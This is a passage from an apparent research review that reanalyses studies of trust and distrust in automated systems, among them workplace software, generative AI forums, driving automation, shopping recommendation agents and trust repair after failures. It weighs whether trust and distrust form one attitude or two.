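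Unreliability made up 52% of the reasons people gave for distrust. Another 29% concerned the people around the system, such as colleagues who entered data carelessly. The reasons for trust were more varied. Reliability was the most common, at 25%. Built-in controls, such as automatic checks and backups, accounted for 15%, and being informed or involved when the employer introduced the system accounted for 17%. These two factors made up 2% and 6% of the reasons for distrust.

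In a follow-up survey, the researchers randomly assigned 179 professionals to describe one occasion when they had trusted a system (109 people) or distrusted one (70 people). The participants then rated the system, how much they had trusted or distrusted it, and how the situation had affected them.

| Rating of the system or its setting | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust |
|---|---|---|
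| Reliability | 0.72 | −0.41 |
| Credibility of the information | 0.63 | −0.39 |
| Participation in decisions about the system | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| Ability of the people involved | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| Right amount of information | 0.36 | −0.37 |
| Technical support | 0.31 | −0.10 |

Reliability and credibility mattered most for both trust and distrust. When Thielsch and colleagues analysed the predictors together, only these two still mattered for trust, and both also mattered for distrust. The hygiene distinction would instead lead us to expect people to take a feature as basic as reliability for granted and base their trust on something else.

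Support and participation look more like motivating attributes, because they had clear links with trust and only weak links with distrust. However, with 70 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, and nearly all the correlations with distrust were weaker than those with trust. Together, the predictors explained 60% of the variation in trust but only 25% in distrust. Thielsch and colleagues suggest that distrust is more complex and has causes they did not measure. Another possible explanation is that people remembered the distrust incidents less well, since half of them were more than a month old, compared with 22% of the trust incidents.

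On its own, the clarity of the information was unrelated to distrust, but once the researchers controlled for the information's other qualities, people who found it clearer distrusted the system more. This may well be chance, because the study had few participants for so many predictors. The distrust could also be warranted, since clear data make mistakes easier to spot. Thielsch and colleagues recommend clear displays partly so that users can tell when they ought to distrust a system.

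Each person in the survey described either trust or distrust, so the results can't show whether anyone felt both. The distrusted systems averaged 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and 4.9 for credibility, compared with 4.9 and 5.7 for the trusted ones. Thielsch and colleagues infer from these ratings that a minor problem can be enough to turn trust into distrust.

Distrust did not keep people away from these systems for long. After the incident, the two groups reported using the system about equally often, and both said they more or less had to use it. Within the distrust group, though, people with the strongest distrust reported using it less. The groups differed more clearly in stress and performance, which were both worse among people who recalled distrust. In the interviews, the most common consequences of distrust were poorer work and finding another way to do the task. An employer who tracked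 only how often staff log in would miss most of these effects.

### Generative AI

Some people choose chatbots freely, as they would choose a shop, and others get them from an employer. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from 39 forums, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample of the posts, and the researchers then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to label the rest.

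The model classed 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. The reasons for trust and distrust were largely opposites: competence (about 71,000 posts) and reliability (48,000) for trust, and unreliability (56,000) and incompetence (42,000) for distrust. Far fewer posts concerned the system's integrity (8,000) or malevolence (10,000). In every class that expressed trust, distrust or both, most people based their attitude on their own use of AI.

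People praise chatbots for working and blame them for not working, much as they do with software at work. In Ou and Sia's classification, competence would therefore be a feature that builds trust when present and provokes distrust when absent. This is probably because people don't yet take it for granted. Shoppers expect the links on a shop's website to work, but a chatbot that solves a physics problem can still impress someone who has seen it fail. If that is right, reliability may become a hygiene attribute, one that mainly provokes distrust when missing, as systems improve and users come to expect it. The same error would then provoke more distrust than it does now.

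Many of the posts are more about satisfaction than trust, though. In one that annotators labelled as trust, the writer said they enjoyed having ChatGPT explain things in the style of an adviser to a medieval noble. In another, labelled as distrust, the writer complained that GPT-4 had become slow and kept returning errors. Neither post shows whether the writer would rely on the system when something was at stake.

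Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust coexist in these discussions and that policymakers should treat them as independent forces. But some people on a forum may praise a chatbot while others complain about it, without anyone holding both attitudes. Posts labelled "both" would be better evidence, and their 1% share is almost certainly too low. In a test on posts with known labels, the model identified only 15% of the mixed posts, and half the posts it labelled as mixed were not. Correcting for these errors would raise the share to about 4%, but this estimate is very rough because the test contained only about 13 mixed posts, of which the model identified two.

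Among the posts that people labelled by hand, 3% expressed both trust and distrust. This figure may also be too low, because the researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three of five annotators agreed, and annotators are especially likely to disagree about mixed posts. Short posts are also a poor measure of mixed feelings, since someone complaining about a failed answer has no reason to add that the previous ten were good.

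*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) describes one interviewed participant who was confident in AI for practical help at work but distrusted AI-generated news, and another who had few worries about invented stories but was much more sceptical of news on public affairs. The researchers thought people need more trust before they act on it when an error would matter more, and did not treat such cases as evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

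Another participant distrusted generative AI in general because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. References to the companies responsible were also more common in distrustful Reddit posts than in trustful ones. Such a complaint resembles the Americans' stories about firms that sold their data, because in both cases the system may work perfectly well.

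## Design changes to automated aids and their effects on both scores

Ratings and stories about websites can't show how a design change would affect trust and distrust. Few researchers have changed an automated system and measured both attitudes each time.

### What counts as a selective effect

Suppose a company fixes the security holes that its coding assistant tends to leave. Before the fix, programmers average 4 for trust and 5 for distrust on scales from 1 to 7. Afterwards, they average 4.5 for trust and 3 for distrust, so the fix seems to have acted mainly on distrust.

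An effect is selective if it moves one attitude more than the other. To measure this, researchers can reverse-score distrust and subtract one change from the other:

selectivity = change in trust − change in reversed distrust = change in trust + change in distrust

For the security fix, selectivity is 0.5 − 2, or −1.5. If trust and distrust are strictly opposite ends of a single scale, trust rises by exactly as much as distrust falls, so the two unreversed scores always add up to the same number and selectivity is zero. Kawabe and colleagues' U, which measures how far trust and distrust conflict, is also based on the sum of these scores.

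Selectivity also has to be larger than chance would produce. A common mistake is to conclude that the effects differ because the effect on trust is significant and the effect on distrust is not. Suppose trust rises by 0.5 and distrust falls by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the change in trust is significant. But the selectivity is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the two estimates correlate at −0.6, so the effects could easily be the same size.

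Even a statistically reliable difference between the effects on the two scores may come from the questionnaire. If most people already answer "not at all" when asked whether a system is deceptive, their distrust scores can hardly fall, however much the system improves. Unequal reliability can also produce a difference. Random error spreads out the answers without shifting their average, which shrinks any effect expressed in standard deviations. A true effect of 0.50 would look like 0.48 on a score with a reliability of 0.94, and like 0.41 on one with a reliability of 0.68.

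The two scores may also differ in sensitivity. "Deceptive" is a harsh word, so a small disappointment might lower someone's trust score by a whole point but raise their distrust score by only half a point. If that ratio were always the same, the scores would be like Celsius and Fahrenheit, two scales for measuring the same thing. The most convincing evidence for two attitudes would therefore come from two changes to the same system, one that mostly affects trust and another that mostly affects distrust. A single attitude could not easily produce both results, at least away from the ends of the scales.

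### The Army's transparent agent

Wright and colleagues tried scoring trust and distrust separately in an experiment with 20 people. A software agent helped each participant judge whether people in a simulated environment were threats. Participants completed four scenarios of about 16 minutes each, in which the agent showed different amounts of its reasoning, and filled in the Jian scale after each scenario.

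| What the agent did | Trust | Distrust | Trust minus distrust | Trust plus distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its reasons hidden | 4.67 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 7.09 |
| Showed its reasons | 4.97 | 2.23 | 2.74 | 7.20 |
| Showed its reasons and what it had inferred from the participant's input | 5.16 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 7.30 |
| Showed its reasons and left the participant to complete any that were missing | 4.50 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 7.05 |

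The researchers tested whether the agent's behaviour affected the trust and distrust scores differently. It did, and they took this significant interaction as a sign that separate scores give additional insight. But they had not reversed the distrust score. If trust goes up whenever distrust goes down, the agent's behaviour will move the two scores in opposite directions, so a single attitude would produce the same interaction.

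Wright and colleagues' interaction test checks whether trust minus distrust varies between the four conditions. The traditional total score measures almost the same thing, because it also rises with trust and falls with distrust. The two tests therefore gave almost the same F statistic, 3.07 for the interaction and 3.18 for the total. The significance of the interaction is also doubtful. Wright and colleagues report it with 3 and 19 degrees of freedom, which this design should not produce. With the usual 3 and 57, the p-value would be about 0.035, and with the 3 and 17 that they used for the total, it would be about 0.056.

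The same analysis includes the right test for a selective effect, under the name "effect across trials." It tests whether the sum of trust and distrust varies between conditions, as it would if the effect were selective. The F statistic was below 1, so the sums varied no more than expected by chance. This shows only that Wright and colleagues detected no selective effect, although they interpreted it as showing that transparency had no effect on trust.

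Splitting the total score into trust and distrust also made the experiment less sensitive. On the total score, people trusted the agent less when they had to complete its reasons than when it displayed what it had inferred (p < 0.01). For trust alone, the same comparison just missed significance (p < 0.06), and for distrust alone there was no significant difference. Adding the two scores made the effect clearer, as it would if both halves of the questionnaire were noisy measures of the same attitude. If they measured unrelated attitudes, adding them would tend to blur an effect on one of them.

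Distrust changed less than trust between those two conditions, rising by 0.41 while trust fell by 0.66. A floor effect is a likely reason. Average distrust never exceeded 2.55 on a scale that starts at 1, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.2, so many participants must have been answering close to 1 throughout.

The floor in distrust scores also weakens Wright and colleagues' argument that distrust is more distinct from perceived reliability than trust is. They based this argument on participants' ratings, during the scenarios, of how reliable the agent seemed. Perceived errors went with lower trust in all four conditions, but with significantly higher distrust in only one. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and distrust scores are unlikely to correlate that strongly with anything when most of them are nearly the same low value.

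### Good and bad systems

In the much larger video study by Scharowski and colleagues, system quality affected trust and distrust about equally. For the chatbot, trust changed by 2.57 points between the bad and good versions, and distrust changed by 2.50. For the car, the changes were 2.04 and 2.05 points.

Selectivity was 0.07 for the chatbot and −0.01 for the car. If trust and distrust correlate at about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, the margin of error is about 0.14 points in each case. The study would therefore probably have detected a selectivity of more than about 0.2 points, which is small compared with changes of 2 points or more. Floor effects could have interfered here as well, but neither score was clearly more affected, because distrust was low for the good chatbot (2.31) and trust was low for the bad one (2.00).

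In the same study, whether the system behaved well or badly explained 45% of the variation in trust and 41% of the variation in distrust. Dividing each figure by the reliability of its score (0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust) gives 48% and 47%, so most of the apparent difference comes from unequal reliability.

In the same data, the type of system had a small selective effect. Averaging over the good and bad versions, people trusted the car 0.21 points less than the chatbot and distrusted it 0.37 points more. The gap between those two differences is 0.16, about three standard errors from zero on the same assumptions. People rated the car videos as much riskier than the chatbot ones (64 versus 27 out of 100), so danger may add more to distrust than it takes away from trust. McKnight and Choudhury make a related argument, that distrust matters more when an action is risky.

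But one of the five distrust items could account for the difference. It is about harmful outcomes, so it applies more to a car that seems about to hit a pedestrian than to a chatbot that makes arithmetic mistakes. If the car scored 0.8 points higher on that item alone, average distrust of the car would be 0.16 points higher.

### A first drive

Trust changed considerably more than distrust in a study of real driving. For *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a Mercedes with Drive Pilot, which takes over on German motorways at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but has to resume driving when prompted. Participants filled in a German version of the Jian scale after a two-minute video about the system, and again after the drive.

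Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 and distrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03, which gives a selectivity of 0.76. The published test statistics imply that this selectivity would be barely significant even under the least favourable assumption about how the two changes correlate. The paper describes both effects as strong and gives effect sizes of 1.13 for trust and 0.887 for distrust. But 0.887 is the standard deviation of the changes in distrust, and dividing the average change by it gives an effect size of only 0.59.

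The drive therefore meets the statistical criterion for a selective effect, but two simple explanations could account for the result without treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Distrust started low and had little room to fall. The trust score also includes the statement that the user is familiar with the system, and people are bound to be more familiar with the car after driving it for the first time. If the familiarity rating rose from 2 to 6, the other six trust items would have risen by an average of only 0.83, much closer to the fall of 0.52 in distrust.

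All three of these studies used the Jian scale, and their results differ in a way that a floor would explain:

| Comparison | Average distrust across the two conditions | Change in trust divided by change in distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad car videos | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Good and bad chatbot videos | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| The Army agent's last two conditions | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Before and after the Mercedes drive | 2.3 | 2.5 |

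When distrust was already low, it changed less than trust did. Experiments on whether a design change reduces distrust should therefore start with a system that people distrust at least moderately. Much research on automation instead tests improvements to systems that work well.

Distrust scores were low and all 30 drivers said they felt safe, but nine still felt they had to keep monitoring the car and so couldn't turn to anything else. They expected this to change as they got used to the car. The study had no group that drove an ordinary car or a different version of the system, so it can't show which features of Drive Pilot changed drivers' attitudes.

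Drivers' attitudes may also depend on features that have nothing to do with how well a car drives. *In UX We Trust* (Frison, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) investigated how the looks and usability of in-car interfaces affect people's perception of automated driving. Frison's doctoral thesis, *The DAUX Framework* (2020), which includes that work, concludes from a driving simulator study that both looks and usability wrongly affected drivers' sense of security in a partly automated car. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, any trust added by a sleeker screen or distrust provoked by a clumsy one is unwarranted, because the screen does not change how well the car drives. A car company could therefore improve both scores by redesigning the screen without making its drivers any safer.

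### Agents that recommend products

Several experiments that measured both trust and distrust concern recommendation agents, programs that ask shoppers what they want and suggest products. In *A Process Tracing Study on Trust Formation in Recommendation Agents* (2004), Komiak and Benbasat compared two of them. One asked shoppers which product features they wanted, and the other also asked about their needs. For a camera, the first might ask how many megapixels a shopper wants, and the second might also ask whether she plans to photograph children running around.

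Komiak and Benbasat asked 49 people to think aloud while using the agents. They counted a trust-building process whenever someone interpreted the agent's behaviour favourably and came to expect that they could rely on it, and a distrust-building process whenever someone did the reverse. The agent that asked about users' needs produced more trust-building processes and fewer distrust-building ones, as would be expected if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale.

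The three most common ways of building trust nevertheless differed from the three most common ways of building distrust. In a later analysis, *A Two-Process View of Trust and Distrust Building in Recommendation Agents* (2008), Komiak and Benbasat concluded that trust and distrust are built through distinct processes, and suggested that designers may need some features to increase trust and others to decrease distrust.

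The protocols are valuable because they record people's reactions as they happen, unlike the website stories, which people told from memory. But different processes can affect a single attitude, just as a radiator and an open window both affect the temperature of a room. People may also praise and criticise a program for different things, as they did in the website stories. For example, they would naturally praise a program for asking what they needed, but few would think to complain that it hadn't asked.

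Komiak's doctoral thesis, *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption* (2003), also draws on protocols from 49 people, so the three publications probably report the same study. According to the thesis, how well an agent represented a shopper's real needs did not change the way people formed trust or distrust. The number of trust-building and distrust-building processes fell by almost half between the first and second use and then levelled off. If shoppers judge an agent mostly during the first use, they may largely overlook later fixes.

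#### Confident advice

The effect of an agent's tone on trust can depend on how familiar people feel with the brand it recommends. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive effects of advising strength and brand familiarity on users' trust*, tested this with 149 people. A strong advising tone increased trust and reduced distrust when people felt familiar with the brand, but had the opposite effect when they didn't. A firm recommendation may seem pushy rather than helpful when a shopper doesn't know the brand.

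The overall pattern fits a single scale, but the results for the components of trust and distrust fit it less well. Liu and colleagues divided trust into credibility and benevolence, and distrust into "discredibility" (doubts about honesty and competence) and malevolence (suspicion of harmful intent). With a familiar brand, the strong tone made the agent seem more benevolent, but the only part of distrust it affected was discredibility. With an unfamiliar brand, it made the agent seem more malevolent, but the only part of trust it affected was credibility. Beliefs about the agent's intentions therefore changed only on the trust measure for the familiar brand and only on the distrust measure for the unfamiliar one.

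Floor effects could again produce this apparent evidence for two attitudes. Few people suspect a familiar brand of malice, so suspicion has little room to fall. People may give an unfamiliar brand little credit for goodwill, so that credit has little room to fall either. Each combination of tone and familiarity also had an average of about 37 people, so some effects would miss significance by chance.

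#### Paid recommendations

The best candidate for a design effect on only one of the two scores comes from recommendation agents that favour sponsors. *Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust* (Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments, one in the United States and one in Hong Kong. Participants used either a neutral agent or one biased towards products whose makers had paid. Some versions of the biased agent disclosed the sponsorship, explained how the unpaid recommendations were chosen, or did both.

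People trusted the biased agent with disclosure less than the neutral one and distrusted it more, so bias affected both attitudes. Disclosure and explanations together raised trust in the biased agent, though neither did so alone. Distrust did not fall significantly with disclosure, explanations, or both. The experiment in Hong Kong confirmed the main findings.

This comes close to the most convincing kind of evidence, because two changes to similar agents seem to have had different effects. Removing the bias raised trust and lowered distrust, while adding disclosure and explanations detectably raised only trust. A floor effect probably doesn't explain the difference, because people distrusted the biased agent more than the neutral one, so distrust had room to fall.

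The result also makes sense, because an explanation of the unpaid recommendations gives shoppers a reason to think that the agent can find them a good camera, but not that the sponsors have stopped paying. Their remaining distrust is warranted, and reducing it would require a designer to address the sponsorship. Wang and colleagues found that the effects depended on whether people felt that the agent had broken an unspoken promise to them, and an explanation can do little to undo that feeling.

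The size of the difference is still uncertain. A significant rise in trust and a non-significant fall in distrust may be nearly the same size, as in the example of 0.5 and 0.3 points. De Oliveira Cesar de Moraes, Sanchez and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Distrust in Big Data Recommendation Agents*, say the experiments show that explanations can't reverse the effect of bias on distrust. That claim is too strong, because failing to detect a fall in distrust doesn't show that there was none. Repeating the result in a second country makes a fluke less likely, but both experiments would miss a modest fall if they were too small to detect it.

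### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Designers often hope that explanations will increase trust in AI systems. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with help from AI systems that gave different kinds of explanation, or none. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that took account of the context, and 4.22 with one they could explore interactively. Distrust was lowest with the interactive explanation, so explanations seem to have both raised trust and lowered distrust.

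Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health chatbots, explaining the mechanism behind a chatbot's answers had no clear effect on trust (p = 0.071 in the main test and p = 0.046 in a second test).

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) found signs that a complicated explanation might provoke distrust without affecting trust. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing an AI system to read handwritten digits for their company. Everyone saw accuracy percentages, and 100 of them also saw a map of the whole dataset, coloured by how certain the system was, with examples of digits that were easy or hard for it to read.

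Trust was only 0.07 points lower in the group that saw the map, while distrust was 0.26 points higher. Newen and colleagues call the difference in distrust statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.070. Their figures also allow a direct test of selectivity. Distrust changed by 0.19 points more than trust, with a standard error of about 0.13 given the correlation of −0.6 between the two scores, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

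The distrust score had a reliability of 0.68, compared with 0.73 or 0.79 for trust (the paper gives both figures). Lower reliability would make an effect on distrust harder to detect, so it can't explain why distrust seemed to change more than trust. The choice of questions might explain it. People rated the explanation, not the AI system, and one distrust item said that the explanation "acts obscurely". A coloured map of a dataset is more obscure than two percentages, so people could agree with that item without thinking the map was dishonest. People who saw the map still used it sensibly, giving higher ratings to the system that it showed to be more certain.

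Displays of uncertainty may lead the same person to both trust and distrust an aid, because disclosing a weakness can be reassuring and worrying at once. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), pedestrians were shown how confident a self-driving vehicle was that it had detected them. People trusted a vehicle more when it explicitly displayed high confidence. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less.

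One participant had both reactions. They thought the message suggested honesty, but said that figures like 20% "make me question the vehicle's actions". Both reactions bear on whether to step into the road, but they might cancel out on a single trust score, and the display would seem to have had no effect.

### Certification labels

A certification label on an AI system means that someone has checked it against a standard. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that labels might build trust and that low accuracy figures might provoke distrust, but they tested neither idea. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) summarises a separate study of labels and considers them a promising way to increase warranted trust.

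Other findings are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, reviews several of them. A 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect. Kim and colleagues found that security seals for online shops increased trust and eased people's concerns, which suggests an effect on both attitudes. A 2020 study proposed a "trust tipping point", below which labels increase trust and above which they add nothing.

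The tipping point resembles a hygiene attribute, since a label would matter only while people had doubts. But a single trust scale with a ceiling would produce the same pattern, because people who already trust a system have little trust left to gain. A label's effect should also depend on who awards it. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person expected labels to create trust because professionals would have approved them, while another wanted a central authority so that companies couldn't invent their own labels.

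Researchers could use labels to test decisively whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because they can change what a label certifies without changing the system. People could use the same chatbot with no label, with one certifying that the company never shares their conversations, or with one certifying that 95% of its answers are correct. If the attitudes are separate, the privacy label should mainly lower distrust and the accuracy label should mainly raise trust. If both labels changed the two scores in the same ratio, a single attitude could explain the results.

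Judging by the spread of answers in the video study, such an experiment would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a selectivity of 0.3 points. That is more than ten times the number of people who drove the Mercedes.

The table compares the design changes and experiences for which there is evidence about both attitudes.

| Change | Effect on trust | Effect on distrust | Strength of evidence |
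|---|---|---|---|
| System behaves well instead of badly (Scharowski and colleagues) | Rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points | Fell by 2.1 to 2.5 points | Strong: large randomised experiment, though people only watched videos |
| Agent shows its reasons and what it has inferred, compared with hiding its reasons (Wright and colleagues) | Rose by 0.5, not significant | Fell by 0.3, not significant | Weak: 20 people, distrust near the floor |
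| First drive in a partly self-driving car (Schwindt-Drews and colleagues) | Rose by 1.3 | Fell by 0.5 | Weak for a selective effect: no control group, distrust near the floor, familiarity counted as trust |
| Shopping agent asks about needs (Komiak and Benbasat) | More trust-building processes | Fewer distrust-building processes | Moderate for an effect on both: 49 people thinking aloud |
| Shopping agent advises more strongly (Liu and colleagues) | Rose for familiar brands, fell for unfamiliar ones | Fell for familiar brands, rose for unfamiliar ones | Moderate: one experiment with 149 people |
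| Neutral shopping agent instead of a biased one that discloses its sponsorship (Wang and colleagues) | Higher | Lower | Fairly strong: experiments in two countries |
| Biased shopping agent adds disclosure and explanations (Wang and colleagues) | Rose | No significant fall | Moderate: the best candidate for a selective effect, but the size of the difference is uncertain |
| Map of an AI system's uncertainty added to accuracy figures (Newen and colleagues) | No significant change | Rose by 0.3, not significant | Weak: people rated the explanation, not the system |
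| Interactive explanations of loan decisions (*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*) | Highest of four versions | Lowest | Moderate for trust, weaker for a comparison of the two |
| Certification labels and seals (*Formal verification for robo-advisors*) | Rose in some studies, unchanged in others | Concerns eased in research on online shops | Weak: mixed results, mostly about trust alone |

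## Why trust falls faster than it recovers, and what repairs it

Most experiments that measure both trust and distrust compare versions of a system at a single moment, so they don't show what happens after something goes wrong. A driver whose navigation app sends her down a flooded road will probably trust it less right away, and may need many good routes before her trust recovers. If she thinks the company took money to send her that way, good routes may not reassure her at all.

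There is good evidence that people lose trust faster than they gain it, but a single attitude can explain most of that evidence. The two-dimensional view makes a separate claim about causes, that removing distrust takes something different from building trust. Experiments on trust repair bear more directly on that claim, but the best-known ones did not score distrust separately.

### How fast trust falls

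The claim that trust falls faster than it recovers became well known through research on public attitudes to hazards. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. When students judged how hypothetical news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, bad news had more effect than good news. One reason is that an accident is a visible event, while a year of safe operation produces little news. Slovic also thought that distrust sustains itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so never see evidence that might change their minds.

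*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports evidence from two surveys that people's reactions to news depend on their existing trust as well as on whether the news is good or bad. But all such surveys rely on reactions to news, and few people can watch a power plant succeed or fail day after day.

In 1992, Lee and Moray measured how people's trust in a machine changed over time. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

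Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for fighter pilots. With *t* for the current trial, the original equation is

trust(*t*) = 0.57 trust(*t* − 1) − 0.74 fault(*t*) + 0.296 fault(*t* − 1) + 0.062 performance(*t*) − 0.013 performance(*t* − 1)

Performance ranges from 0 to 100, and fault codes range from 1 (a 15% error) to 4 (a 35% error). If performance stays at 80 and nothing fails, trust settles at about 9.1. The largest fault cuts it to 6.2. If the pump then works properly, trust rises to 8.6 after one trial and 8.8 after two.

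In this equation, trust therefore regains most of the loss quickly and the rest over several trials. A real fault would usually lower the plant's performance too, so trust would fall further. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) likewise reports that a fault affects trust over several trials. The equation has no separate term for distrust because participants rated only their trust.

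Because there were only two faults in 50 trials, surprise could explain much of the fall in trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tested an aid that failed more often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then did 40 trials in which they said which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial, they made a first choice, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

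| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people's own choices were the same, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. At that ratio, trust tends to rise only if the aid is right more than 75% of the time. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid.

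People also lost more trust in the aid when its mistake led them to a wrong answer. Trust fell by 5.0 points among those who first chose the right picture and then switched to the aid's wrong one, but by only 3.7 points among those who kept their answer. The aid was equally wrong in both cases, so the extra loss is a poor measure of how well it works.

Yang and colleagues did not measure distrust from trial to trial. They gave participants the Jian scale at the end but reported only one combined score, so we can't tell from their data whether wrong advice raised distrust more than it lowered trust.

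### One attitude is enough

A simple rule that treats trust as a single attitude reproduces this pattern. Let *t* now stand for a person's trust, from 0 to 1. After a success, trust rises by 0.05(1 − *t*), and after a failure it falls by 0.30*t*. Someone who starts at 0.80 drops to 0.56 after one failure and needs 16 successes in a row to get back to 0.80.

Under this rule, distrust is 1 − *t*, so any event that changes trust changes distrust by the same amount in the opposite direction. But distrust jumps after a failure and fades slowly after successes, so a researcher who plotted it alone might mistake it for a separate attitude.

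Unequal rates may not be needed to explain all of the asymmetry. If both rates are 0.30, a person whose trust starts at 0.80 still needs three successes to make up for one failure, because her trust is further from 0 than from 1. At a trust of 0.75, equal rates make each fall three times as large as each rise. Yang and colleagues found about the same ratio in people whose trust ended between 0.57 and 0.82 on average. Some of the asymmetry may therefore arise because researchers mostly test aids that people already trust. Comparing gains and losses near the middle of the scale would help show how much asymmetry remains without this effect.

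A single attitude, without a separate one for distrust, can also explain why trust sometimes never fully recovers. Raeth and Reising added a ceiling to Lee and Moray's equation, so that faults, poor performance and danger all limit how far a pilot's trust can recover. They tried this only in simulations.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats everyone with the same level of trust alike. Suppose one driver has had four good routes and one bad one from her app, and another has had 40 good and 10 bad. If trust is the share of good routes, both drivers have a trust of 0.80, but one more bad route cuts it to 0.67 for the first driver and only to 0.78 for the second.

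Yang and colleagues describe a later model that can represent this difference. It treats trust as a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that can act as running tallies of good and bad experiences. The model's two numbers can equally well represent the driver's trust and the amount of experience behind it, so they need not be trust and distrust.

An experiment in which trust fell while the machine improved is harder to reconcile with any such rule. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes a system whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, even after the system had stopped making mistakes. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which an aid recommended answers to people identifying the dominant colour in an image.

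One proposed explanation is that people learned early on to ignore the aid and never went back to considering its advice. Successes they didn't notice couldn't raise their trust. Slovic made a similar argument about avoiding people one distrusts. Trust and distrust need not be separate attitudes for this to happen, as long as low trust makes people stop paying attention to the aid. The published descriptions mention ratings of trust and self-confidence but no separate measure of distrust, so they don't show whether suspicion contributed.

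### Apology or denial

If distrust is mainly about motives, as Sitkin and Roth thought, suspicion and lost confidence might need different repairs. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks ran the classic experiment on this question in 2004, testing trust in people rather than machines. Participants watched videos of job candidates whose references had accused them of filing a tax return incorrectly. Some participants heard that the candidate had not known the rules well enough, and others that the candidate had acted dishonestly. The candidate then either apologised or denied the accusation. Apologies repaired trust better when the candidate was accused of incompetence, and denials repaired it better when the accusation was dishonesty.

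The usual explanation is that cheating is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a blunder is of incompetence, because able people blunder more often than honest people cheat. Since an apology admits the act, it does little further harm after a blunder but a great deal after a fraud. The participants rated how trustworthy the candidate was and did not rate distrust separately, so any distinction between suspicion and lost confidence is based on the type of accusation.

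Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, tried the same comparison with software. Students played taxi drivers and chose customers with the help of an automated agent called TED, which failed on 40 of 200 trials in each of two blocks. In one block, TED's messages attributed the failures to problems such as a miscalculated route. In the other, they attributed them to TED giving the fare to another driver, for example to protect the company's reputation. Half of the students received an apology after each failure, and the other half received a denial of responsibility.

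| Average trust afterwards (0 to 100) | Failures of competence | Failures of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| TED apologised | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| TED denied responsibility | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Quinn analysed data from 65 students and found a significant difference between the two kinds of failure after apologies, but not after denials. He concluded that apologies repair trust better after failures of competence, as they do between people. However, every student saw either apologies or denials, and none rated their trust just before the failures began. The experiment therefore can't show that either message repaired trust.

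Designers also need to compare the two messages after the same type of failure. After failures of integrity, trust was 9.6 points higher with denials than with apologies. Based on the published standard deviations and about 32 students per group, that gap is roughly 1.8 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. After failures of competence, trust was only 2.9 points higher with apologies.

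TED may also not have seemed dishonest to the students. Quinn asked the first 20 to rate its competence and integrity, and their integrity ratings hardly differed between the two blocks. His main measure was a single question about trust. If the students never became suspicious, the study compared two ways of repairing lost confidence.

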